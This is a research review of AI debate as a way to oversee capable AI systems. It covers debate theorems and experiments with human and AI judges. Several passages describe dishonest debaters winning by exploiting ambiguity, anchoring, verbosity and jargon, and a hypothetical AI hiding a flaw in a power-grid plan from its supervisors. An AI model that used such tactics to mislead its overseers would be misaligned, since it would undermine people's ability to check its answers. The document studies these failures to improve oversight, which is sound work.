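Their theorem covers any problem that a computer could solve in T steps if it could ask for a human judgement at any of them. The honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, only slightly faster than the work of solving the problem. The judge needs a fixed number of human judgements, however large T is, so a person might have to look at only a few sentences of a long legal contract. The theorem holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. It also covers problems where Alice has to come up with a solution herself, as long as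 she can write out an argument that it is correct.

The theorem assumes that both debaters can accurately predict what people would say about any step, although they need not report their predictions honestly. Real people answer questions only during training. Afterwards, users accept Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

The main drawback is that Alice has to write an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that reasoning short enough for an AI system to follow may become too long for the system to produce when it is broken into steps a person can judge. A programmer, for example, would have to document every part of a large program well enough to answer any plausible criticism. In the original form of debate, she would have to explain only the parts the opponent attacked.

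### When people disagree about a step

Many steps have no single right answer, because people judge them differently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks an AI system whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice has to review the published studies and leave out any with a clear flaw in their methods. Whether a study has such a flaw is a matter of opinion.

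For each study, Alice states the share of people who would call it flawed, say 75%. The debaters then use a random number to give the study a 75% chance of being treated as flawed in this debate. Each contributes to the number without seeing the other's contribution, so neither can steer it. If Bob thinks 75% is wrong, he stops the debate and the judge polls people about that study. Alice wins if the result is close enough to 75%.

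Small errors in Alice's percentages could add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore assumes that if no percentage is off by more than some amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most a fixed number, K, times that amount. An average easily meets this condition, because if everyone becomes one percentage point more likely to say yes, the average rises by one point. A test of whether an odd number of people would say yes does not meet it, because a single changed answer reverses the result.

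The number of human judgements grows with K², not with the length of the argument, but it can still be enormous. Even with K = 1, the published procedure has the judge check Alice's percentage to within one part in 600, using about 20 million samples of human opinion on the disputed step. This guarantees only that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, so the judge would have to repeat the debate to be more certain. The procedure is therefore not a practical polling method. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open what happens when people are wrong about some of the questions.

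### Putting probabilities on the steps

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to splitting claims but no longer require Bob to find the false one. Alice is the *prover*, who defends an answer, and Bob is the *estimator*, who says how likely each claim is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob gives the probability that the original claim is true.
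2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high or too low, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. If these imply a different probability for the claim than the one Bob gave before, Alice gains when she named the direction of the error correctly and loses when she did not.
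5. Alice picks the subclaim on which she thinks Bob is most wrong, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 on it.
6. When a subclaim is simple enough, the judge checks it, and Alice gains or loses by how far Bob's last probability was from the truth.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw from Bob's first probability agrees with her answer. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so that Bob loses more when a lie is exposed than he gained by telling it early on.

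In the 100-step example, Bob can say that the conclusion is certainly false, that exactly one step is wrong and that each step is 99% likely to be true. These claims are honest and consistent, and he can make them without finding the error. Alice then has to pick a step and bet against his 99%. If she bets that it is too low, she gains 0.01 in the 99 cases out of 100 where the step is true and loses 0.99 in the other case, which averages to zero. Betting that it is too high also averages to zero. Under the old rules, she won because Bob couldn't find the error in her argument. To win now, she has to find an error in his probabilities, which she can't do unless she knows something they leave out.

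Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy Alice adopts, some estimator can hold her average reward close to a level that depends on how often her answers are correct. The estimator needs more computing power than Alice, but only by a limited factor. To construct it, they start with equal probabilities for every combination of answers. Whenever Alice has a test that can tell these probabilities from the true answers, they adjust the probabilities to remove the difference. They show that after a limited number of adjustments, no such test remains.

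Nobody could carry out this construction, because each adjustment requires the true answers. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists, and he would still have to be found through training. The bound on the computing power he needs includes a factor of 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. With 10 subclaims, that factor is about a billion, so Alice can split each claim into only a few parts at a time. The guarantee also holds only on average across questions. Because the proof builds Bob in response to a particular Alice, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

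An early attempt to train such debaters failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained both roles from a very small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, on questions about long passages, with larger models in place of the human judge. The debaters settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn from rewards, and they argue that the model's small size does not fully explain the failure.

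Their experiment can't really establish this. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability, so it may have been too weak for the task. They also trained the estimator to match the larger models' verdicts, but in the theory its reward is the opposite of the prover's.

### Arguments that can survive a mistake

Bob's new option creates a problem for Alice when she is right. Suppose all 100 steps are true, but Bob again says that the conclusion is certainly false and that each step is 99% likely to be true. Alice can bet that any one of the 99% figures is too low. She will always win, but she gains only 0.01, so Bob loses almost nothing for being completely wrong about the conclusion.

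The theorem excludes such cases by assuming *stability*. If each subclaim has at most a small chance of being wrong, the chance that these errors change the conclusion must be at most ρ (rho) times that small chance, however the errors combine. In the 100-step argument, each step could have a 1% chance of being wrong and the conclusion could be certain to fail, so ρ is 100. With 100 steps in a single split and rewards set for ρ = 4, Alice would have earned 1/16, or about 0.06, from a Bob who agreed with her, so he would do better by doubting a true argument.

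An argument that rests on the weight of evidence is much more stable. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published studies are sound and support it:

| Alice's argument | False steps needed to overturn it | ρ | Chance that a random challenge finds a false step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of the 99 studies support the claim | 17 | about 4 | at least 26% |
| 50 of the 99 studies support the claim | 1 | 50 | at least 2% |
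| 100 steps, all of which must be true | 1 | 100 | at least 1% |

The last column shows why an error is hard to hide in a stable argument, just as the customer complaints showed for robust tasks. If at most 49 studies really support the claim, at least 17 of Alice's 66 must be false.

The stability requirement therefore allows many scientific and legal arguments that combine a lot of uncertain evidence, but it excludes long proofs in which every line matters. Alice needs only one stable way to split her claim. If she has none, she loses even though she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the debate still protects the judge against false claims. They suggest that debaters could write the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean, where a computer can check them, and use debate for the rest.

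They also argue that people should be suspicious of any argument that relies on an exact combination of imprecise judgements. But this may exclude too much. Barnes and Christiano believe many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments small or robust enough to check this way. The protocol's usefulness depends heavily on whether they are right, and neither the theorem nor the physics trials can settle that.

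An early version of the paper defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the answers to others, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and fixed the mistake. The July 2026 version uses the overall probability of each subclaim.

Those three and Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler debate for the same class of problems. In the version from Li and colleagues, Alice splits her claim into subclaims and answers yes or no to each. Bob wins at once if he can show that the split is too sensitive to mistakes. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter most to the conclusion, and the debate continues there. He has to understand how the argument fits together, but he doesn't need to know which of Alice's answers are false.

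This removes two weaknesses of the prover-estimator version. Honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, so Bob no longer has to adapt to a particular Alice. The guarantee also applies to every individual question. Li and colleagues note that the robust tasks of Chen, Kalai and Xi meet a special case of this condition at each split.

### How many human judgements a debate needs

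In Li and colleagues' debate, the judge makes one judgement at the end. If Alice's original claim is false, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of staying on a false claim at each split, so over d levels of splitting his chance of winning is at least 1/ρᵈ. If that is low, they have to repeat the debate. For a 95% chance of catching a false claim, the guarantee requires roughly this many debates, each with one human judgement:

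| Levels of splitting | ρ = 2 | ρ = 4 | ρ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23 | 190 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 95 | 3,100 | 300,000 |
| 10 | 3,100 | 3.1 million | 30 billion |

This can still greatly reduce the number of judgements needed. With 99 subclaims at every split, three levels produce 970,299 claims at the bottom, but about 190 judgements are enough if ρ is 4. For deep or fragile arguments, though, the number of judgements quickly becomes impractical.

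Li and colleagues also prove that no other set of rules can do much better on the same argument. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any reliable method needs a number of judgements that grows in proportion to ρᵈ. This holds even if the judge has an honest assistant and the entire argument. The proof assumes that the only way to learn what people think is to ask them. A method that could inspect how a person reaches a judgement might avoid the limit, much as classical interactive proofs use the code of the program they check. But Li and colleagues consider this implausible for human judgement. They leave open whether a debate could exploit limits on Alice's computing power.

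The limit seems to conflict with *Debate is efficient with your time*, in which Brown-Cohen and colleagues found that a judge can settle a question by reading very little. They define *debate query complexity* as the fewest bits the judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of the right answer. They prove that, for a question of n bits, this number grows only as fast as log n for exactly the problems in a class called PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a fixed set of notes for each length of question. For a million-bit question, the judge must read roughly 20 bits, and choosing at random what to read would reduce that by no more than about three.

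These results count different things under different assumptions. The low figure assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows where the error is. If he doesn't know, his guesses require extra judgements, and the number of judgements stays small only when the argument is stable or shallow. Doubly-efficient debate keeps the number fixed, but both debaters have to work through the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems how many questions a judge must ask people and what effect limits on the debaters' computing power have.

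### Knowledge that comes without an argument

All of these methods need an argument that somebody could write down, at least one piece at a time. Barnes and Christiano distinguish between knowledge gained by reasoning in steps and knowledge gained by finding patterns in data. Debate can check reasoning, but it helps much less when an expert has learned a pattern.

A mechanic who has listened to thousands of engines may hear that a bearing is about to fail, and be right nine times out of ten. When the car owner asks how he knows, he may only be able to say that it sounds wrong. She can hear the engine too, so the evidence isn't hidden from her. If the rules force him to give an argument, he has to invent steps he didn't use to reach his conclusion, and they may contain mistakes he can't detect. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they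 can write, in a reasonable time, an argument that would make a layperson equally confident.

The car owner can still rely on the mechanic's track record, as Goldman suggested for novices, because somebody eventually opens the engine and sees whether the bearing was failing. An AI system that predicts the weather or the shape of a protein can earn trust the same way.

That doesn't work for questions whose answers never become known. An AI system might recommend a plan for a power grid while knowing that the plan would leave a weakness nobody would notice for years. Christiano uses the term *inaccessible information* for things a system knows but people can't reliably get it to tell them. He and Barnes regard this as central to safety. If people knew everything the system knew, they could reject a plan whose consequences they wouldn't like. But when nobody can check the system's answer, training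 is likely to reward whatever sounds plausible to the people supervising it.

A good record on other questions may not solve this. Imagine one system that reports what it knows and another that reports what its supervisors would believe after looking into the matter. On a test of 1,000 questions that the supervisors can answer correctly, both systems get every answer right. They differ only on questions the supervisors would get wrong, and the test contains none, so the supervisors can't tell which system they have.

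Barnes and Christiano's team pointed to a different approach, *imitative generalisation* or *learning the prior*, which tries to turn a learned pattern into notes that people can use. In the mechanic's case, people might search for a written guide to engine noises that lets novices correctly predict faults in engines that somebody has already opened. A novice could then apply the guide to an engine that is still running. The car owner could read and question the guide, unlike the mechanic's ear. But some patterns may be impossible to describe, and others might need a guide so long that people could use it only with an AI assistant. The owner would then have to decide whether to trust the assistant's reading of the guide.

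## Do judges become more accurate after a debate?

To test whether a procedure helps a weak judge, researchers need questions that the judge often gets wrong but somebody else can answer. Ajeya Cotra proposed a design for this in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues developed it more formally in 2022. Researchers call it *sandwiching* because the AI system's ability lies between that of two groups of people. For example, people with no medical training might try to diagnose patients with the help of an AI system that knows more medicine than they do but less than a specialist. Specialists take part only at the end, when the experimenters use their diagnoses to mark the other group's answers.

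Most experiments replace the specialists with an answer key. Many also replace the untrained people with a weaker AI model, which is cheaper and faster. Whether an experiment uses specialists or an answer key, somebody has to know the correct answers to measure the judge's accuracy. Once an AI system can answer questions that no specialist can, nobody can check the judge's verdicts on those questions, and researchers have to hope that methods that worked on questions with known answers still work.

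The simplest experiments also don't train the debaters. The experimenters instruct a language model to argue for an answer and see whether the judge chooses correctly. This measures how much a judge can learn from such arguments today, but it can't show how models would argue after long training to win debates.

### When the judge has not read the article

The early studies used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long articles. Only the debaters could read the whole article, which created a hidden-evidence gap. Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people debate for one round in one study and two rounds in another, but neither format made judges significantly more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were GPT-4. Khan and colleagues (2024) did find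 an advantage over consultancy when language models debated, and judges became more accurate as the debaters were made more persuasive.

Kenton and colleagues extended this to three sets of questions about articles. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters, and the judges were four models ranging from the much weaker Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Three of the four judges were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy or when they answered without the article or any help. Gemma was no more accurate after a debate than without help.

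But all four judges did best when they read the article themselves. Similarly, the car owner would learn more from looking at her brake pads than from listening to two mechanics argue about them. For a hidden-evidence gap, debate is worth having only if the judge can't get the evidence or has no time to read it.

Quotations alone might explain why debate makes judges more accurate when they can't see the article, so this gain also doesn't show that debate helps them reason. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage in the earlier studies shrank when the judge could see the article. That suggests some of the benefit came from finding the right passage.

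### What to compare debate with

How much debate appears to help depends heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose an AI system answers two-option questions correctly 80% of the time. A judge who always accepts its answer is also right 80% of the time. In standard consultancy, however, experimenters make the system argue for the right answer in half the sessions and the wrong answer in the other half, so the same judge is right only 50% of the time. If she is right 75% of the time after a debate, debate is 25 percentage points better than standard consultancy but 5 points worse than consultancy in which the system chooses which answer to argue for.

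Fabien Roger proposed the second kind of consultant in 2024, under the name *open consultancy*. Kenton and colleagues chose the even split as a worst case, although a real system is unlikely to spend half its time defending answers it considers wrong. Debate beat consultancy with that split on every kind of task in their experiments, but they concede that consultancy in this form is probably a weak baseline.

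They therefore also looked at the sessions in which the consultant happened to defend the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges believed the consultant about equally often whether that answer was right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues compared this with *open debate*, in which one debater defends its own choice and the other has to oppose it. In open debate, judges did slightly worse when the chosen answer was right and much better when it was wrong. Overall, accuracy was about the same under both procedures on questions with nothing hidden, but higher under open consultancy on the article questions.

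A judge's accuracy alone does not show how often the answers she accepts are right, which matters to anyone who acts on her verdicts. In the example, the trusting judge accepts all 100 answers, and 80 of them are right, so her approval adds nothing to what was known before. Suppose the judge who hears a debate is right 75% of the time, both when the answer is right and when it is wrong. She accepts 60 of the 80 right answers and 5 of the 20 wrong ones, so 92% of the answers she accepts are right, but she also rejects 20 right answers.

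A harder test for debate is whether it makes judges more accurate than they are with no help. Kenton and colleagues tested four judges on text questions where nothing was hidden from them, such as those in mathematics and science. Gemma and Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself, were less accurate after a debate than on their own. Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference. Only GPT-3.5 did better (p = 0.037, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference about 4% of the time). If debate had no real effect, at least one of four independent tests would give a result that strong about 14% of the time, so this is weak evidence that debate helps.

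Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma was too weak to use the arguments, and that debate could not help Gemini Pro 1.5 because it was as capable as the debaters. They regard the results for the two judges of middling strength as the most informative, and conclude that debate helped those judges slightly or not at all. One possible reason is that developers fine-tune models to answer questions, so models are not used to weighing two opposed arguments. Extra rounds of debate made no difference. When the judges had to reason step by step before giving a verdict, their accuracy stayed the same or fell.

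One result did favour the theory. Every debater won more often when arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one, as we would expect if lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the models' developers had also trained them to be honest, which may have made them worse at arguing for wrong answers.

### When a critic's objection helps

Elasky and colleagues removed the assigned sides. One copy of a model, the proposer, wrote and defended its own answer to a programming problem or a logic puzzle. A second copy, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. The judge could see the full problem and answer, so its disadvantage was that it was less capable. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

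They scored the judges by *macro-F1*, which is the average of two numbers:

F1 for right answers = 2 × right answers accepted ÷ (all right answers + all accepted answers)

F1 for wrong answers = 2 × wrong answers rejected ÷ (all wrong answers + all rejected answers)

Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge who accepts everything has an accuracy of 70%, but the F1 score is 0.82 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so macro-F1 is only 0.41. A judge who accepts 60 of the right answers and rejects 20 of the wrong ones has an accuracy of 80% and a macro-F1 of 0.76. Macro-F1 is useful here because judges who hear only the proposer tend to agree with it. The example shows that a 14-point gain in macro-F1 need not mean 14 more correct verdicts per hundred.

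Debate helped in three of the five pairings:

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 | Judge did its own checking, consultancy | Judge did its own checking, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
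| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two columns cover only correct verdicts, and for the code tasks they come from a sample of transcripts. The 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pairing depends on the wording of the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the gain was 7.3 points, mainly because the judge did better under consultancy.

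In the three successful pairings, judges accepted bad answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected good answers about as often as before. If the verdicts serve as rewards, this improvement is more valuable than rejecting fewer good answers would be, because accepting a bad answer trains the model to produce more like it.

In the three pairings where debate succeeded, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two where it failed, the critic was slightly worse than the judge (gpt-oss) or ahead by less than a point (the smaller Qwen). The model was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, so that advantage alone was not enough for debate to help.

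The judge also has to check what the critic says. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a problem that asks for a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program refused only totals less than n. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs, found nothing wrong and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. With three nodes that is 5, so a total of 3 is impossible, but the program would not refuse it. The judge worked out the minimum for itself, traced that case and rejected the program.

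In another debate, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong output when n was 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of checks that wrongly showed the program as having a special rule for n = 0, and it confidently dismissed the objection. Informability seems to have held in both cases, since each objection could be checked by running a short program on one input, but the second judge had the message it needed and failed to use it.

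Five pairings are too few to show which condition matters. The critic's advantage and the judge's habit of checking were both present in the three successes and missing in the two failures. The successful pairings were also the most capable ones. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their explanation as a hypothesis. Before using debate this way, they recommend marking a small sample of answers to see whether the critic beats the judge on it, and reading some transcripts to see whether the judge checks the objections.

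In the successful pairings, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's, so a judge who had copied the critic's opinion every time would have done about as well. These critics were free to say what they thought and had nothing to gain by misleading anyone. The result therefore shows only that a weak judge can adopt a better opinion. Experiments designed to mislead judges can test whether they also resist worse ones.

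Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later speeches, the judges in the successful pairings reached the same verdict as before 94% to 99% of the time. On the code problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant who defended the answer did not produce the same gain, so the extra computation doesn't explain it. The theory of debate relies on following a disagreement through many rounds, but these tasks offered little opportunity for that because, for example, one failing input is enough to refute a program.

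### Judges who already have an opinion

People often have a view before a debate starts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged specific claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. A general belief in masks doesn't settle that claim. In debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against each claim over three rounds, citing research the experimenters had given them, and the participant could question both. In consultancy, a single copy argued for the right answer in half the sessions and the wrong one in the other half.

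There were 448 sessions of each kind, and the percentages of correct judgements were:

| Participants | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Participants were 10 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but only 7 points more accurate than in their own first answers. The choice of baseline matters most for the mainstream group, where debate led consultancy by 15 points. About half of that gap arose because debate made people more accurate, and the rest because consultancy made them less accurate.

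For the sceptics, debate's advantage over consultancy was 4.7 points. According to the paper's text, this could be due to chance (p = 0.2), but a caption gives p < 0.01. Rahman and colleagues also tested whether belief changed the effect of debate. The result was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), so the study does not establish that debate helps people with mainstream views more.

A lone consultant often talked people out of correct answers as well as wrong ones. When it argued against a participant's first answer, 75% of sessions ended with the right answer if the participant had been wrong, and 51% ended with the wrong answer if the participant had been right. Participants were therefore only about one and a half times as likely to change their minds when their first answer was wrong as when it was right.

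Participants also said how confident they were. Rahman and colleagues assessed these answers using the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Participants scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy, so after consultancy they would have scored better by always saying 50%. They were overconfident even after debates, especially when they felt more than 80% sure.

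Part of this gap existed because the debaters had research papers that the participants had not seen. The study doesn't show whether debate helps people with strong views on other subjects. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

Some of the AI judges took on the background and beliefs of particular participants. On the COVID-19 claims, these judges were right after 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew whom the judge was imitating, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. Both kinds of judge used the same model as the debaters, so this is weak evidence about how well a less capable model would judge.

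### Human judges on unfamiliar science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten topics that most people know little about, such as exascale computing and mirror-image molecules. Each participant picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. In one pair, about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned them, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then gave up. The debater defending the false statement had to argue throughout as if nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

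The paper counts 507 participants in five groups, although the group sizes implied by its percentages add up to 493. The main comparison rests on 92 people who read a debate and 80 who questioned a single consultant. Converted from percentages into people, the results were:

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
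| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right at the end | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58%, 68% | 57%, 73% |

The final accuracy of 57.6% is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. If 92 people each guessed by tossing a coin, 53 or more would be right about 9% of the time, and a result at least this far from half in either direction would occur about 18% of the time. The data are compatible with a true accuracy from about 47% to 67%. The difference between the two groups' final accuracies could also easily be due to chance.

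The evidence for the improvement is stronger than the evidence for the final level of accuracy. Carro and colleagues found the rise from 41.3% significant even after correcting for the number of tests they ran (p = 0.028). But the group started below 50%, partly because the experimenters had selected about half its members for holding a false general belief about the topic. If the debate had only made people doubt their beliefs and guess, accuracy would still have risen towards 50%.

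The pattern of switching counts against that explanation. People who were guessing would switch about as often from right answers as from wrong ones. After a debate, 19 of the 54 people who had been wrong switched (35%), but only 4 of the 38 who had been right (11%). After consultancy, 41% of those who had been wrong switched, and 44% of those who had been right. So the debates helped readers tell which statement was true, while the consultants only made them more confident.

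Among people who began with the false general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most still chose the false statement after reading the case against it. Among people with the true general belief, accuracy rose from 62% to 70%.

Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. 58.4% were right, which Carro and colleagues take as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. But the range of uncertainty, 49% to 67%, again includes the accuracy expected from guessing.

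Answers given with high confidence after a debate were somewhat more likely to be right. In a larger pool that included people who went on to discuss the debate, 61% of all answers were right, compared with 75% of the answers given with a confidence of at least 85, which made up 28% of the total. Someone who acted only on those answers would make fewer mistakes but leave most questions undecided, much like the cautious judge Bowman described.

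### Votes and discussions

After the experiments, Carro and colleagues also sorted 216 participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and counted each group's votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they weighted each vote by the person's confidence after the debate, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. If the groups had been guessing, a result as far from half as 62.5% (45 of 72 groups) would occur about 5% of the time, and one as far as 65.3% (47 groups) about 1% of the time. The group votes therefore give better evidence of an effect than the 92 single judges do.

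Majority voting raised accuracy about as much as would be expected from simple probability. Across the three experiments that supplied the voters, individuals were right about 59% of the time after a debate. If three such people make independent errors, their majority is right 63% of the time. By the same calculation, voting lowers accuracy when most people are wrong, as they were on many of these questions before the debate.

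Discussing the debate did not measurably improve accuracy. In one experiment, people discussed the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. Among people who discussed the debate with two AI models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance.

### AI judges on the same questions

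Models that judged the same debates had much less to gain, because they already knew most of the answers:

| AI judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
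| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. Much of the small models' loss of accuracy came from favouring whichever argument came first, which kept them from benefiting from hearing both. Llama was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma the figures were 68% and 27%.

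Carro and colleagues think that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up a belief. To test AI judges that start out wrong, they instructed the models to hold a false general belief. After a debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. These figures are hard to interpret because the instructions told each model to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate gave it strong reasons. A judge that kept the false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

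A panel of seven Claude Sonnet 4 judges was no more accurate than a panel of three. When three copies had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered the panel's accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mostly because panels with a well-informed majority gave up correct answers or failed to agree. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed models, but those panels also mixed personas, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

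In panels of three copies, a lone judge with the correct belief gave way to the others more often (25.8%) than a lone judge with the false one (17.7%). Carro and colleagues suggest that falsehoods may have been more persuasive in these discussions. But the difference was not statistically significant, and it was reversed in the mixed panels.

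## What leads a judge to believe the wrong side?

Many judges in these experiments still chose the false answer after a debate. How dangerous that is depends on the kind of mistake they made.

A car owner choosing between two garages' diagnoses may misread a number because she is tired, and on another day make a different mistake. Taking the majority view of several independent judges reduces the effect of random errors like these. If three such judges are each right 70% of the time, all three are right in 34.3% of cases and exactly two in 44.1%, so the majority is right in 78.4%. With eleven judges, the figure is 92%. But if all three judges make the same errors, they always vote together, and the majority is right only 70% of the time.

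Suppose instead that she believes whichever garage uses more technical terms. This error is *systematic*, because it follows from something the garages control. If the honest garage sounds more technical in 70% of disputes, she will be right 70% of the time, and her record will look like that of a judge who errs at random. But once dishonest garages notice her habit, they can all add jargon, and her accuracy could fall almost to zero. A dishonest garage cannot improve on its 30% chance of winning against a judge who errs at random.

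### How honest debaters lose

Kenton and colleagues read 24 transcripts of debates that their strongest judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, had decided wrongly. Twelve were about logic puzzles. In 11 of these, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. The other 12 were about questions that people often answer wrongly. Six of those questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by reading the question in a way that suited its answer. In two more, the dishonest debater focused an inattentive judge on only part of the question.

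In debates where only the debaters could read the article, Khan and colleagues traced most wrong verdicts to the honest debater rather than the judge (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 2024). The honest debater had usually chosen poor quotations. In consultancy, the most common problem was that judges could not get the key evidence out of the consultant. In 14 cases, they accepted a wrong answer for which the consultant had offered no plausible evidence.

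### Length, jargon and first impressions

To find out whether a debater can exploit the judge's habits deliberately, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, wrote 68 AI debates about four short detective stories. One debater accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both had the same evidence and neither could invent facts. In 64 of the debates, the researchers had a language model rewrite one side's arguments to exploit one of four biases:

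- anchoring, which is giving too much weight to whatever one heard first
- verbosity bias, a preference for longer arguments
- fallacy oversight, which is accepting flawed reasoning such as a false choice between two options
- pro-jargon bias, which is taking technical or legal language as a sign of expertise

Each of 369 people read one debate, without seeing the story, and chose the side they thought was accusing the culprit. They chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker had the rewritten arguments and 49.7% when the opponent did. Half of that difference, 8.6 percentage points (uncertainty range 2.9 to 14.2), is the paper's estimate of how far the rewriting moved verdicts towards the side that used it. The estimates for the four biases were between 7 and 11 points, but there were too few readers to establish an effect for any one of them.

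Ordinary jargon or padding may have less effect than the rewriting tested by Liu and colleagues, who kept a rewritten debate only if it had swayed at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the other. Readers of the four unrewritten debates chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time. Compared with that baseline, rewriting the first speaker's arguments brought that side no visible benefit, and the entire shift in readers' choices came from debates in which the second speaker's arguments were rewritten.

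Overall, 190 of the 369 people (51.5%) were right, which is no better than tossing a coin. Accuracy was almost the same with the rewriting (153 of 297 people) as without it (37 of 72), because Liu and colleagues gave the rewritten arguments to the honest side as often as to the dishonest one.

Of 196 written explanations from people who had read a rewritten debate, 121 came from readers who sided with the biased debater. Siding with the biased debater was not always a mistake, because by design that debater accused the real culprit in half of these debates. Liu and colleagues do not say how many of the 121 were right, but their totals for all readers allow an estimate. Of the 297 people who read a rewritten debate, 174 sided with the biased debater and 153 were right. If half of the 297 read a debate in which the biased debater accused the real culprit, about half of the 174 were right.

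Readers seldom noticed the biased argument. About 55% reported it in the rewritten debates, but 49% also reported it in debates that had none. Only 30% correctly named the biased side. These readers chose that side less often than the others did (48% compared with 63%), but they were no more accurate (52% compared with 51%). If honest and dishonest debaters use the same tricks, a judge who distrusts whoever uses them loses as many right answers as they gain. Familiarity with the particular bias did not protect readers either, and the most confident readers were right less than half the time.

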